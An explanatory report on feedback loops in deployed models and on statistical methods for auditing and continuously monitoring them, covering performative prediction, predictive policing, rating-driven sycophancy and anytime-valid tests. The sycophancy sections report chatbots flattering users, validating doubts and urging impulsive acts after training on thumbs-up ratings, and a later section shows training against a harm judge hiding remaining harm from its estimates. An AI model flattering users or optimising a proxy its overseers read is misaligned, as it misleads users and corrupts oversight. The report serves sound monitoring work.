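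*Performativity* is the effect of a model's predictions on the population or outcomes it predicts. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge more interest, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, define a model's *performative risk* as its expected loss on the population that results from using it:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

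Here θ stands for the model's settings, Z for a person's characteristics and outcome, and ℓ for the loss, which measures how wrong the prediction was. D(θ) is the distribution of people and outcomes that the model produces. Ordinary machine learning treats this distribution as fixed. (The "risk" in this definition is an expected loss, not the risk of violation.)

Developers usually respond to changing data by retraining. A model is *performatively stable* if retraining it on the data it produces gives back the same model. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model has lower performative risk.

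Perdomo and colleagues show the difference with a biased coin, and their formulas also fit a hypothetical school. If teachers treated everyone alike, 70 per cent of pupils in one group and 30 per cent in another would pass an exam. But teachers give more attention to pupils who a model predicts will pass. For each percentage point that a prediction is above or below 50 per cent, the pass rate rises or falls by 0.2 points.

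The first model predicts 70 and 30 per cent, and the pass rates become 74 and 26. Retraining gives predictions of 74 and 26, which move the pass rates to 74.8 and 25.2. With further retraining, the predictions and pass rates both settle at 75 and 25.

| Model | Predictions | Pass rates | Gap | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same prediction for all | 50% and 50% | 70% and 30% | 40 points | 0.250 |
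| First model | 70% and 30% | 74% and 26% | 48 points | 0.194 |
| Stable model | 75% and 25% | 75% and 25% | 50 points | 0.188 |
| Optimal model | 83% and 17% | 77% and 23% | 53 points | 0.183 |

The optimal model exaggerates the difference between the groups, but it still has the smallest error because it makes the results easier to predict. It is also the worst model for the weaker pupils. "Optimal" refers only to the chosen loss, so an auditor should apply the same reasoning to the quantity the constraint limits. If the gap may not exceed 45 points, the predictions can be no further apart than 62.5 and 37.5 per cent, and the school has to accept a less accurate model.

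Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable model if the loss is smooth and curves steeply enough around its minimum, and if small changes to the model cause sufficiently small changes in the population. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge. Under similar conditions, stable models are close to optimal ones, but how close depends on how strongly people respond to the model. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, note that a stable model can be far from optimal. *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity* (2024) argues that stable models can be far from optimal even when the population shifts in very simple ways, and proposes adding a penalty term when retraining.

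A stable model can also be harmful. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) separates the effect of deploying a model from the effect of retraining it. In the school, the weaker pupils lose 4 percentage points when the first model is introduced and 1 more when it is retrained. Further retraining changes nothing, so a monitor that compares each month with the last detects no problem. The 5-point loss appears only in a comparison with pupils whose teachers had no model.

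The theory also assumes that a given model produces the same population no matter when it is deployed. This is doubtful when people form habits over years of use, and wrong when a system's old records determine what it observes next.

### What changes in the loop

Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, reviewed 24 papers and sorted the loops in them by what a decision changes:

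| Loop | What the decision changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who takes part | People with foreign accents give up on a voice assistant |
| Individual | The people themselves | Recommended articles shift readers' opinions |
| Feature | The recorded characteristics | Repaying a loan raises the borrower's credit score |
| Outcome | The result, before anyone records it | A high interest rate causes a default |
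| ML model | The cases available for training | An employer learns only how the people it hired perform |

The first two loops change people, the next two change the data about them, and the last changes the model through its training data. Several loops can run at once. A hospital has an outcome loop if it retrains its model on data from patients whom the model's alerts saved.

Each feedback loop misleads an auditor differently. Suppose a voice assistant gets 5 per cent of requests wrong for 800 native speakers and 20 per cent for 200 non-native speakers, who all use it equally often. The overall error rate is 8 per cent. If half of the non-native speakers stop using it, the overall rate falls to 6.7 per cent, although the assistant works no better for anyone. The auditor has to track the error rate in each group and the number of people who leave to detect this.

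People may also change deliberately to get a better decision. A student trying to get into college might learn more mathematics, which is what the college wants to measure, or only practise the test format, which changes just the test score. Pagan and colleagues admit that the two kinds of change are often hard to tell apart, but the difference matters for an audit because rewritten CVs that raise scores without improving anyone's skills make a hiring tool less accurate, while real training may leave its accuracy intact.

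Feedback loops can also reduce errors. In one of Pagan and colleagues' simulations, a recommender system initially underestimated one group's interest in a video, but the error disappeared as the system recorded users' clicks. In another, however, users who received no recommendation left and newcomers tended to resemble those who stayed, so one group shrank from 504 of 1,000 users to 89. An auditor therefore has to measure a loop's effect rather than assume its direction.

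### Patrols that produce their own evidence

Predictive policing software uses crime records to decide where to send officers, and the crimes those officers find are added to those records. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) model this with one officer and two districts. Each day, the chance of sending the officer to a district equals that district's share of recorded crime.

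Suppose the districts have equal crime, but the records start with 6 incidents in the first district and 4 in the second. At first, the officer goes to the first district 60 per cent of the time, so about 60 per cent of new records come from there, which seems to confirm the starting figures. The first district's share does not converge to the true 50 per cent. It eventually settles at a random value that averages 60 per cent and usually lies between 45 and 75. Starting with 60 and 40 incidents would usually keep it between 55 and 65 per cent, so a longer history makes the false difference more likely to last.

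If an officer finds crime on 10 per cent of visits to one district and 11 per cent of visits to a second, the model ends up sending every patrol to the second, even though the real difference is small.

The correction is to discard some of the crimes that officers find. The software keeps each one with a probability equal to the share of patrols that went to the *other* district. Suppose officers find a crime on half of their visits:

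| | First district | Second district |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 600 | 400 |
| Crimes found | 300 | 200 |
| Share kept | 40% | 60% |
| Crimes kept | 120 | 120 |

The corrected record shows equal crime. Inverse-probability weighting would give the same result without discarding data, since 300/0.6 and 200/0.4 are both 500. The correction applies only to crimes that officers discover, because in this model the number of crimes residents report does not depend on patrols.

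Ensign and colleagues tested the method with estimates of drug use in Oakland, California. For patrols to be in proportion to those estimates, 56.7 per cent should go to the district with the most recorded crime and the rest to the district with the second most. The uncorrected model sent every patrol to the first district. Giving residents' reports equal weight reduced the error but did not remove it; the paper's formula gives the first district a share of about 60 per cent. With the correction, the simulations settled near 56.7 per cent. Filtering the inputs of PredPol, a commercial system, also brought its predictions close to the right ratio on average, though they remained noisy.

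All this assumes that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go. If they search people twice as often in one district, the corrected record will still show too much crime there. The model also leaves out deterrence, so it describes a loop in the data, not in people's behaviour. A chatbot operator can create a similar loop by sending reviewers to the topics with the most past violations, and can prevent it by also having them review a random sample from every topic.

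### People who learn a model's bias

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested whether people adopt a model's errors. Fifty participants each saw 100 groups of 12 faces, with each group shown for half a second, and judged whether the average face was more happy or more sad. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but participants chose "sad" 53 per cent of the time. A neural network trained on their answers chose it 65 per cent of the time.

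Fifty new participants then did the task with the network. In each trial, they gave their own answer, saw the network's and could then change theirs. Before working with the network, they had chosen "sad" 49.9 per cent of the time. The share of "sad" among their first answers, given before they saw the network's answers for the same faces, rose from 50.7 per cent in the first block of trials to 61.4 per cent in the sixth. Participants who saw other people's answers instead showed no significant change.

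Both the network's answers and its AI label contributed to how often participants answered "sad". The share of "sad" answers reached 55.3 per cent when participants believed that the network was a person, and 54.6 per cent when they saw human answers labelled as AI.

The network amplified the bias because the human answers were inconsistent. Its bias was only 3 points when it was trained on correct labels with 3 per cent switched to "sad". When the labels were random but had the same small bias towards "sad", it answered "sad" every time, because that bias was the only pattern it could use.

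Accurate models had the opposite effect in a second experiment, in which 120 people estimated what percentage of dots on a screen were moving right. Their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points after they worked with an accurate algorithm. Working with an algorithm that guessed about 25 points too high raised their average bias from 0.6 to 2.7 points. The two effects were equally strong, although participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more.

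In a third experiment, participants saw pictures of financial managers made by Stable Diffusion, an image generator. White men appeared in 85 per cent of the pictures. Participants picked a white man as the most likely financial manager 32 per cent of the time before seeing the pictures and 38 per cent afterwards. A comparison group that saw abstract patterns showed no such rise.

These experiments covered only one cycle of the feedback loop, because nobody retrained the network on the second group's answers. Glickman and Sharot also leave open whether the effect lasts. But the results are worrying for audits that rely on human reviewers to check an AI judge. In the earlier chatbot example, reviewers found 20 false flags and 20 misses, which gave a corrected harm rate of 0.25 per cent. Participants in the face experiment deferred to the network in about a third of disagreements. If reviewers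 did the same with the judge, they would record only 13 false flags and 13 misses, and the corrected rate would be 0.64 per cent, above the limit of 0.5 per cent.

Hiding the judge's label until reviewers have given their own would prevent direct copying but not the slower drift in their first answers, so at least some reviewers should never see the judge's output.

### Ratings that reward agreement

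Developers train chatbots partly on human feedback. In reinforcement learning, the model writes replies, a *reward signal* scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more common. If the signal includes users' ratings, the model learns to write what users like at the time, which often includes agreeing with them.

A small change in the weight given to ratings can alter a model's behaviour. Suppose a frank reply scores 0.8 for quality and has a 60 per cent chance of a thumbs-up, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and has a 90 per cent chance. The reward is the quality score plus a weight times the chance of a thumbs-up. With a weight of 0.5, the frank reply has the higher reward (1.10 against 1.05), but with a weight of 0.8 the flattering one does (1.32 against 1.28).

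Something similar seems to have happened to ChatGPT in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal. Together with other changes, this weakened the main signal that had limited flattery. The updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

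OpenAI's standard test results looked good before release, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. It finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. It first explained publicly that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

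Anthropic's study of conversations that may undermine users' judgement found a related pattern. Besides the random sample described earlier, Sharma and colleagues classified more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Users gave a higher share of thumbs-up than average to conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, value judgements or actions, and to those in which they appeared to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average when users had acted on the chatbot's advice against their own values, often because they said they regretted it. Ratings can therefore reveal harm, but they are misleading when users don't notice it.

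This evidence is observational. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a less agreeable reply. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, a review, cites a 2026 study in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues that gives more direct support. They found that sycophantic replies increased users' trust, preference and dependence, and made them less willing to repair conflicts with other people.

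Sharma and colleagues also tested a *preference model*, which predicts human preferences and supplies a reward during training. They had Claude write 32 replies to each of 360 invented prompts, then picked the replies that the preference model scored highest. This selection barely changed the share of disempowering replies. Training on those scores would probably not make the problem much worse, but would not solve it either.

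A monitor that treats user satisfaction as a sign of safety can record an increase in harm as an improvement. Suppose 2 per cent of conversations reinforce a delusion, and users give a thumbs-up to 90 per cent of these and 80 per cent of the rest. Overall approval is 80.2 per cent. If an update doubles the share of harmful conversations to 4 per cent, approval rises to 80.4 per cent. Reading only the conversations with a thumbs-down would not help much, because before the update just 1 per cent of them are harmful, half the share among all conversations.

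Trends in rated conversations are also hard to interpret because they can have several causes. Sharma and colleagues found that the share of these conversations with disempowering potential rose over the year, even within the riskiest topics. The chatbot may have changed, or users may have become more willing to confide in it. People may also have had fewer ordinary mistakes to complain about as models improved, which would make conversations with disempowering potential a larger share of the ratings even if they were no more common overall.

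### When the metric becomes a target

The link between a metric and the harm it stands for weakens when people act on the metric, a problem known as Goodhart's law. This can happen even if nobody is trying to cheat.

One cause is the timing of fixes. Suppose a judge flags 20 conversations in an average week and nothing about the chatbot changes. By chance alone, about one week in twenty will have 28 flags or more. If engineers release a fix after each such week, the next week's count will still average 20, so even a useless fix will seem to cut harm by more than a quarter. Engineers can avoid this mistake by withholding the fix from randomly chosen users and comparing them with the users who got it.

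Training against the judge does more lasting damage. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 harmful replies a month, and a judge that never raises false flags catches 80 per cent of them. The developer trains the chatbot to avoid the kinds of reply that the judge catches. Each round of training removes 90 per cent of those and none of the others:

| | Flagged | Missed | True total | Estimate assuming 80% sensitivity |
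|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 800 | 200 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| After one round | 80 | 200 | 280 | 100 |
| After two rounds | 8 | 200 | 208 | 10 |

The training reduces harm by 79 per cent, but the estimate falls by 99 per cent because the judge's sensitivity has dropped from 80 per cent to 4 per cent. A limit of 100 harmful replies a month would seem comfortably met when the true number is twice the limit.

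The auditor needs a new random audit sample after each round, and at least one measure that the developer does not train on. Even that measure becomes less reliable if the developer uses it to choose between versions. Suppose 20 versions all have a true harm rate of 0.5 per cent, and each measurement has a standard error of 0.1 percentage points. On average, the lowest of the 20 measured rates will be about 0.31 per cent. Measuring the chosen version again on new conversations removes this bias.

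### Measuring the effect of the loop

As with hospital alerts, the most direct method is to keep a random hold-out set of users on the old version after an update. Suppose 190,000 people get the update and 10,000 do not. Over three months, 1.2 per cent of those with the update and 1.0 per cent of those without it have a harmful conversation. The difference is 0.2 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from about 0 to 0.4. Almost all the uncertainty comes from the smaller group.

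The comparison must last long enough for habits to form and include people who stopped using the product. It must also measure the right outcomes. OpenAI ran a randomised comparison before its April update, but measured ratings, preferences and usage, on which the flattering model did better.

Withholding a model from some users to measure its effect gives misleading results when users affect one another. For example, 1,000 people might apply for 100 jobs, with half of the applicants given a chatbot that improves their applications. If 12 per cent of those with the chatbot are hired, compared with 8 per cent of the others, the chatbot seems to raise the chance of getting a job by 4 percentage points. But with only 100 jobs, 10 per cent would be hired whether everyone had the chatbot or nobody did. The comparison can also understate harm if users pass on false beliefs to friends in the comparison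 group, because this makes the groups more alike.

**Randomising whole communities** keeps most of these effects inside one group. The operator might give the update to 20 randomly chosen towns and withhold it from 20 others. This increases the design effect. With 500 users per town and a correlation of only 0.01 between users in the same town, the design effect is about 6, so 20,000 users are equivalent to about 3,300 independent ones. The towns also need to be separate enough that people in one rarely influence people in another.

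**Randomising time periods** suits products whose users are all connected. The operator switches the update on in randomly chosen weeks and off in the rest. This works for effects that fade quickly. If half of an update's effect lasts into the following week, the difference between an "on" week and the "off" week after it is only half the true effect. Gaps between periods help, but no practical gap is long enough for a belief that someone has held for months to fade.

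**Staggered release**, as in the Welsh trial of clinics, gives every community the update, but in a random order. Because the communities start at different times, the auditor can separate the effect of longer exposure from the effects of news or seasons. But the comparison ends once the last community has the update, so slow effects may go unmeasured. If the developer retrains on everyone's data, the later communities also get a model that the earlier ones have shaped. Keeping the original model in some communities and giving others no model would separate the effects of deployment from those of retraining, as in the school example.

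**Simulated users** allow tests that would be unethical or too slow with real people, but someone has to decide how they respond. In the school, the final gap between the groups is 44 points if each point of prediction moves the pass rate by 0.1, and 50 points if it moves it by 0.2. The first gap is within a limit of 45 points and the second exceeds it, so the verdict depends on an effect that can only be measured with real pupils and teachers. Language models can simulate users more realistically, but a convincing conversation is no evidence that a real person would change in the same way after a year. Simulations are better for identifying which feedback loops could be dangerous than for estimating how much harm they do.

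### Limiting a new model's effects with old data

An operator may want some assurance before exposing anyone to a new model. *Beyond Prediction* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) presents THEIA, an algorithm that uses records from an earlier model to limit a new model's *repercussions*, the measurable effects its predictions later have on people. THEIA does not need a theory of how predictions cause those effects.

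The records must contain each person's characteristics, true label, prediction and later repercussion. THEIA gives each past case the weight

(probability that the new model makes this prediction) / (probability that the old model made it).

Suppose a bank's old model recommended loans at random to half of a group of similar applicants. Of 500 people with a recommendation, 50 later had serious money problems, as did 20 of the 500 without one. The new model would recommend loans to 80 per cent. The weights are 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, and the estimated rate of money problems under the new model is

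(50 × 1.6 + 20 × 0.4)/1,000 = 8.8 per cent.

THEIA chooses a promising model using one part of the data and tests it on another. It returns the model only if an upper confidence bound on the repercussion is below the limit, and otherwise reports "No Solution Found". If the 1,000 applicants are the test data, the 90 per cent upper bound is 10.2 per cent, so the model fails the 10 per cent limit. With 4,000 applicants and the same rates, the bound is 9.5 per cent and the model passes.

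THEIA guarantees that the probability of returning a model that breaks the limit is at most δ, which the user chooses and Weber and colleagues set at 10 per cent. This probability is taken over all attempts, including those in which THEIA returns no model, so the risk for a returned model can be higher than 10 per cent. If THEIA returned a model in only 20 per cent of attempts, up to half of the returned models could break the limit without contradicting the guarantee. Weber and colleagues also prove that, under some further mild assumptions and with enough data, THEIA will almost certainly find an acceptable model if one exists.

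The guarantee depends on several conditions:

- The old model must have had some chance of making every prediction that the new one might make, the same condition that inverse-probability weighting needs.
- A prediction must have the same effect whichever model makes it. This fails if staff trust the new model more.
- The cases must be independent. This fails if one applicant's success reduces another's chances, as in the example with 100 jobs.
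- The bound must be valid. The figures above use a t-test, which relies on a normal approximation. Hoeffding's inequality needs only known upper and lower limits on the weighted values, but would require about 20,500 applicants to pass this model instead of 4,000.

Weber and colleagues tested THEIA on records of young people leaving foster care and of 250,000 bank customers. In 500 trials of each experiment, it never returned a model that broke the limits, while standard fairness methods often did. However, those methods were not designed for these limits, and the predictions' effects on people were simulated. In the foster-care experiment, THEIA returned a model in 90 per cent of trials once it had an eighth of the available data. It returned a model less often when predictions had little influence on what happened to people.

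In the loan experiment, the link between predictions and repercussions changed after the old data were collected, and THEIA still met the limits. However, the proof does not cover such changes, which Weber and colleagues leave to future work. Old records also cannot show an effect that takes longer to appear than the period they cover. If a bank follows its customers for six months, THEIA can limit the money problems that arise in that time, but not the debts that become unmanageable in the third year.

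## Watching for violations continuously

An audit covers one period, but a model can start to break a limit soon after the audit ends because the developer has updated the model or its users have changed. Operators therefore keep checking. If they keep repeating ordinary statistical tests, they will eventually raise a false alarm.

### Why weekly tests go wrong

Suppose an operator tests a chatbot every week on fresh conversations at the 5 per cent level, and the chatbot stays exactly at its limit all year. The chance of at least one false alarm in the 52 tests is 1 − 0.95^52, or 93 per cent, and the expected number is between two and three. Testing many constraints at once has the same effect. With 20 independent constraints, each at its limit, a single round of tests has a 64 per cent chance of raising at least one false alarm.

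Adding each week's data to the earlier data does not solve the problem. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) simulated an auditor who recalculates an ordinary lower bound as the sample grows from 20 cases to 1,000. At any single sample size, the bound was wrong in roughly 10 per cent of simulations, as intended. But the share of simulations in which it had been wrong at least once soon rose well above that.

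The operator could divide the 5 per cent among the 52 tests. Each test would then need a result 3.1 standard errors beyond the limit instead of 1.6, so it would miss many real violations. The operator would also have to decide in advance how many tests to run.

### A bettor who doubts the model

An *anytime-valid* test keeps its error guarantee no matter how often someone checks the data. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) explains how such a test works through an imaginary bettor who bets that the model does not comply.

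Suppose at most 0.5 per cent of a chatbot's conversations may be harmful. The bettor starts with £1 and bets on one randomly drawn, correctly labelled conversation after another. Each result multiplies her wealth by

1 + λ(z − 0.005),

where z is 1 for a harmful conversation and 0 for a harmless one, and λ is her stake. With a stake of 1, a harmful conversation multiplies her wealth by 1.995 and a harmless one by 0.995. If the chatbot is exactly at its limit, the average multiplier is 0.005 × 1.995 + 0.995 × 0.995 = 1, so she has no advantage. If it is below the limit, she loses money on average.

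By *Ville's inequality*, her wealth then has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching £20. If the chance were higher, she could stop at £20 and expect to leave with more than £1, which is impossible in a game that gives her no advantage. An operator who raises an alarm when the wealth reaches £20 therefore has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often they check.

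If the true rate is 1 per cent, her wealth tends to grow and reaches £20 after about 1,700 conversations on average. She may change her stake, but must choose it before seeing the next label. Chugg and colleagues use a rule that adjusts the stake automatically based on earlier results.

To test fairness, the bettor can compare pairs of applicants, one from each group. Suppose the true selection rates of the earlier hiring tool are 30 per cent for group A and 23 per cent for group B. If she bets against equal selection rates with the best fixed stake, she needs about 500 pairs to reach £20. To test the 0.8 limit instead, she has to bet on 0.8 times A's result minus B's result. She then needs about 19,000 pairs, because the tool's ratio of 0.77 is so close to the limit.

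Reaching the £20 threshold does not mean that the risk of violation is 95 per cent. With a stake of 1, the bettor's wealth equals the probability of the data at a harm rate of almost 1 per cent divided by their probability at a rate of 0.5 per cent. If those were the only two possible rates, and the higher one had a prior probability of 4 per cent, the risk of violation would be about 45 per cent when her wealth reached £20.

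The same method can monitor a single answer while a model is writing it. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes E-valuator, a system in which a second model scores the answer after each step. The wealth is how likely those scores are for a wrong answer divided by how likely they are for a right one. Developers have to estimate this ratio from past answers, so the guarantee holds only with high probability over the choice of those answers.

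### Comparing a model with its own past

Podkopaev and Ramdas designed their monitor to ignore harmless changes. Users may start asking about new subjects without the model getting any worse, and an alarm for every such change would waste engineers' time. The monitor therefore tracks a loss, such as the error rate, and works in three steps:

1. Before release, calculate an upper bound on the model's error rate from labelled cases.
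2. After release, keep updating an anytime-valid lower bound on its average error rate in use.
3. Raise the alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus an agreed tolerance.

The chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most the sum of the two bounds' error probabilities. To keep that chance to at most 5 per cent, an operator might set each bound's error probability to 2.5 per cent.

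This guarantee has a price. Hoeffding's inequality, which needs no assumption about how the losses vary within their range, sets the margin for the first bound at

√[ln(1/0.025) / (2 × number of cases)].

With a starting sample of 2,000 cases, the margin of error is 3.0 percentage points. If the model made errors in 10 per cent of those cases, the upper bound on its starting error rate is 13 per cent. With a tolerance of 5 points, the alarm triggers only when the lower bound on the current error rate exceeds 18 per cent. A model whose error rate rises to 17 per cent has exceeded the tolerance but will probably never trigger the alarm, however long the operator watches, because the starting sample does not grow and the threshold therefore stays at 18 per cent.

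A margin of 3 points is too wide to be useful for rare harms. If reviewers find 5 harmful conversations among 2,000, Hoeffding's upper bound is 3.3 per cent, while an exact bound for yes-or-no labels is 0.58 per cent. Podkopaev and Ramdas recommend bounds that adapt to how much the losses vary, including ones based on betting, and found that these detect harmful changes sooner. The operator can also use a fixed limit instead of the comparison, which removes the first margin and is better when a law or a promise sets the limit.

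One experiment tested a model trained on clean images of handwritten digits on distorted ones, with the monitor set to detect a 10-point rise in errors. Only shifting the digits' position consistently triggered the alarm, although this distortion arguably looked the mildest to a human eye. A monitor based on how unusual the images look could easily have misjudged which distortions harmed the model's accuracy.

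The method needs correct labels for at least some cases, although they may arrive late. If a hospital has to wait 30 days to learn whether a patient returns, no monitor of readmissions can detect a change in less than 30 days.

### Adding a judge's labels

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines this monitor with prediction-powered inference, which uses a small human-labelled sample to correct a judge's average, so fewer human labels are needed. At each step the judge labels many cases and people label a few, and the monitor calculates its lower bound from the corrected average.

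Zhang and colleagues call the false-alarm guarantee "assumption-free". It makes no assumption about how good the judge is or how the data change, but the proof still has conditions:

- The loss must lie between 0 and 1.
- The cases must be independent, and at each step the human-labelled cases must come from the same population as the others.
- People must label at least one case at every step.
- The weight given to the judge must depend only on earlier data.

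Labelling new cases at every step protects the monitor against changes in the judge, which would bias a correction based on old labels. But the second condition fails if reviewers read only suspicious conversations, or if a few heavy users supply most of the data.

In their main language-model experiment, human labels were available for one answer per step, and a judge labelled 15 more. The monitored model, Qwen2-VL-2B, began receiving harder questions at step 200. Its average error rate since the start passed the allowed level at step 280. The new monitor raised the alarm at about step 500, and the one using human labels alone did so at about step 530. Using the judge therefore saved about 30 human labels but required about 7,500 judge labels.

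The alarm came sooner with a better judge. With GPT-4.1 as judge and a weight that adapted to earlier results, it came at step 450 on average, compared with step 509 with the weakest judge. The gain is limited because a corrected estimate can vary over a wider range than a plain one (−1 to 2 instead of 0 to 1 when the judge has full weight), which loosens the bound. The judge has to reduce the variance enough to make up for this.

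By default, these experiments allowed a false-alarm probability of up to 25 per cent, far above the usual 5 per cent. A stricter monitor would have taken longer to detect violations.

### How a good record hides a new failure

Part of the delay in that experiment came from averaging over every step since the start, not from uncertainty. The questions became harder at step 200, but the 200 good steps before that kept the average below the allowed level until step 280.

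The delay grows with the length of the good record. Suppose a chatbot's harm rate is 0.2 per cent for 40 weeks and then jumps to 1 per cent, with a limit of 0.5 per cent and steady traffic. The average since launch passes the limit after

40 × (0.5 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.5) = 24 weeks,

even if the operator labels every conversation perfectly. After two good years, it would take 62 weeks. Zhang and colleagues defend the running average as a way to detect lasting deterioration, but few limits apply to the average since launch. If a limit applies to each quarter, the monitor should restart each quarter.

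*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) instead tests whether the expected loss exceeds the limit at any step. The method uses a bettor like the one above, and its false-alarm guarantee holds under any pattern of change, provided the loss has known bounds.

The bettor loses money while the chatbot complies, so a good record can slow her down later. If she keeps a stake of 1 through 5,000 conversations at a harm rate of 0.2 per cent, she will typically have almost nothing left. If the rate then rises to 1 per cent, she needs about 11,000 more conversations to reach £20, instead of 1,700. Lowering the stake after losses helps. Another remedy is to divide the original £1 among 12 bettors who start a month apart, and to raise the alarm when their total wealth reaches £20. The guarantee still holds, and a bettor who starts when the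 rate rises can reach £20 on her own from her share after about 2,900 conversations.

Podkopaev and Ramdas describe another solution, which is to start a complete new test at every step. The operator will eventually get a false alarm, but this method guarantees that the average wait for one is at least 1 divided by each test's error probability. With weekly steps and tests at the 5 per cent level, that minimum is only 20 weeks. To guarantee an average of at least five years, each test's error probability has to be about 0.4 per cent, which makes real violations slower to detect.

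### Monitoring fairness while people and models change

Old data cause the same problem for fairness monitors, and sometimes the model's decisions change the groups being compared. *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2023) studies a simulated bank whose customers gain a credit point when they repay a loan and lose one when they default. The paper's monitor estimates the current gap between two groups' average scores instead of the average gap so far.

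It does this by subtracting the known changes from each observation and adding them back at the end. Suppose a group has 1,000 members, who make 300 repayments and 100 defaults over a year. The group's average score has risen by 200/1,000 = 0.2 points. If the applicants seen during the year had an average score of 6.1, and the group's average had risen by a mean of 0.1 points by the time each applied, the group's average was about 6.0 at the start and is about 6.2 now. A plain average of the applicants' scores would give 6.1.

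In the simulations, a bank that tried to give creditworthy applicants in both groups the same chance of a loan ended up with a less fair distribution of scores than one that only maximised its own reward. An audit of individual decisions could easily miss this.

The method requires observing every relevant decision and reaction, and knowing exactly how each one changes the group's average. A bank might know this about credit scores, but nobody knows how much one conversation with a chatbot changes the average user. The guarantee also applies only to each moment separately, so an operator who checks the 95 per cent interval every week will probably see a wrong one eventually. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) offers both this kind of guarantee and one that holds at all moments together, but for the fairness of the whole run so far.

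*Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) reduces the number of queries an outside auditor has to make. The auditor submits cases from a fixed pool one at a time and stops once there is enough evidence to decide whether the model is within an agreed tolerance. Because the pool is fixed, the result does not show how the model treats new kinds of applicant.

Developers also replace models, sometimes before an audit is finished. In *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) consider a developer who tells the auditor which models might replace the current one. The auditor estimates the gap in selection rates from the current model's decisions, then looks for possible replacements with the same gap. A *weak* audit has to find one such replacement, and a *strong* audit has to find them all.

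For a weak audit of a finite list, their sample-size formula is

18/ε² × ln(8 × number of candidates / δ),

where ε is the allowed error in the gap and δ the probability of exceeding it. With 1,000 candidates, an error of 5 percentage points and δ = 5 per cent, this comes to about 86,000 applicants. Doubling the number of candidates adds only about 5,000. The auditor needs the model's decisions on these people but not their true outcomes, so the data may be cheap.

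In tests with 1,000 cases, the estimated gap was off by 2.3 percentage points on COMPAS data and 0.8 on student records. Ajarra and Basu describe the errors as consistently below 0.5 points, but both of these are larger. If the gap is already unlawful, a model update that preserves it will be unlawful too, and applicants may respond differently to the new model. Ajarra and Basu leave continuous monitoring to future work.

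### Monitoring a model whose alerts change the outcome

In a hospital, the monitor also has to account for patients whom staff treat because of the model's predictions. Two simulation studies led by Jean Feng examine how such treatment affects detection.

*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) considers a model that predicts whether a patient will be readmitted within 30 days. After seeing the prediction, clinicians either arrange a follow-up appointment or discharge the patient without one. The model predicts the risk under each choice, but the hospital observes the outcome only for the choice the clinicians made.

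All the monitors in the study use a *cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart*, which adds up shortfalls from a required level. Suppose at least 40 per cent of alerts must be correct. Each wrong alert adds 0.4 to the total and each correct one subtracts 0.6, but the total never falls below zero. If the share of correct alerts drops to 25 per cent, the total rises by an average of 0.15 per alert. Starting from zero, it would reach a *control limit* of 15, the level that triggers an alarm, after about 100 alerts. A long good record before the drop cannot delay the alarm further, because the total cannot go negative.

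The study compares three criteria, each applied to two sources of data. In one source, clinicians choose the treatment freely. In the other, a lottery decides it, with odds that still favour the model's recommendation. The six monitors need different assumptions:

| Criterion | Clinicians choose | Lottery decides |
|---|---|---|
| Average predictive values stay above set levels | No hidden confounding; every patient could get either treatment; an earlier study of clinicians' choices | Every patient could get either treatment |
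| Predictive values stay above set levels in chosen subgroups | The same | The same |
| Predicted risks are not too extreme in any subgroup | No hidden confounding | None of these |

Feng and colleagues simulated 12 versions of a sudden rise in patients' risk at time 500. The rise was 10 or 20 per cent, affected patients either with or without follow-up, and applied to everyone, to a subgroup the monitors knew about, or to one they had defined wrongly. The researchers set the control limits to give a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm over 4,000 time points, so their guarantee covers a fixed period, unlike the bettor's.

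They also tested a monitor that did not adjust for treatment. It was the fastest to raise an alarm when the risk rose for everyone, but among the slowest in other versions. It was fast partly because the model's apparent accuracy had already dropped when clinicians began acting on its predictions. That speed is not a reason to prefer this monitor, because it could have raised the same alarm about a model that was working well.

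Among the monitors that did adjust, those checking for overly extreme predictions were consistently the best at detecting the change, especially when it was small or affected few patients. Their alarms are harder to interpret, because an alarm may mean either that the model has deteriorated or that its predictions for some small group were never accurate.

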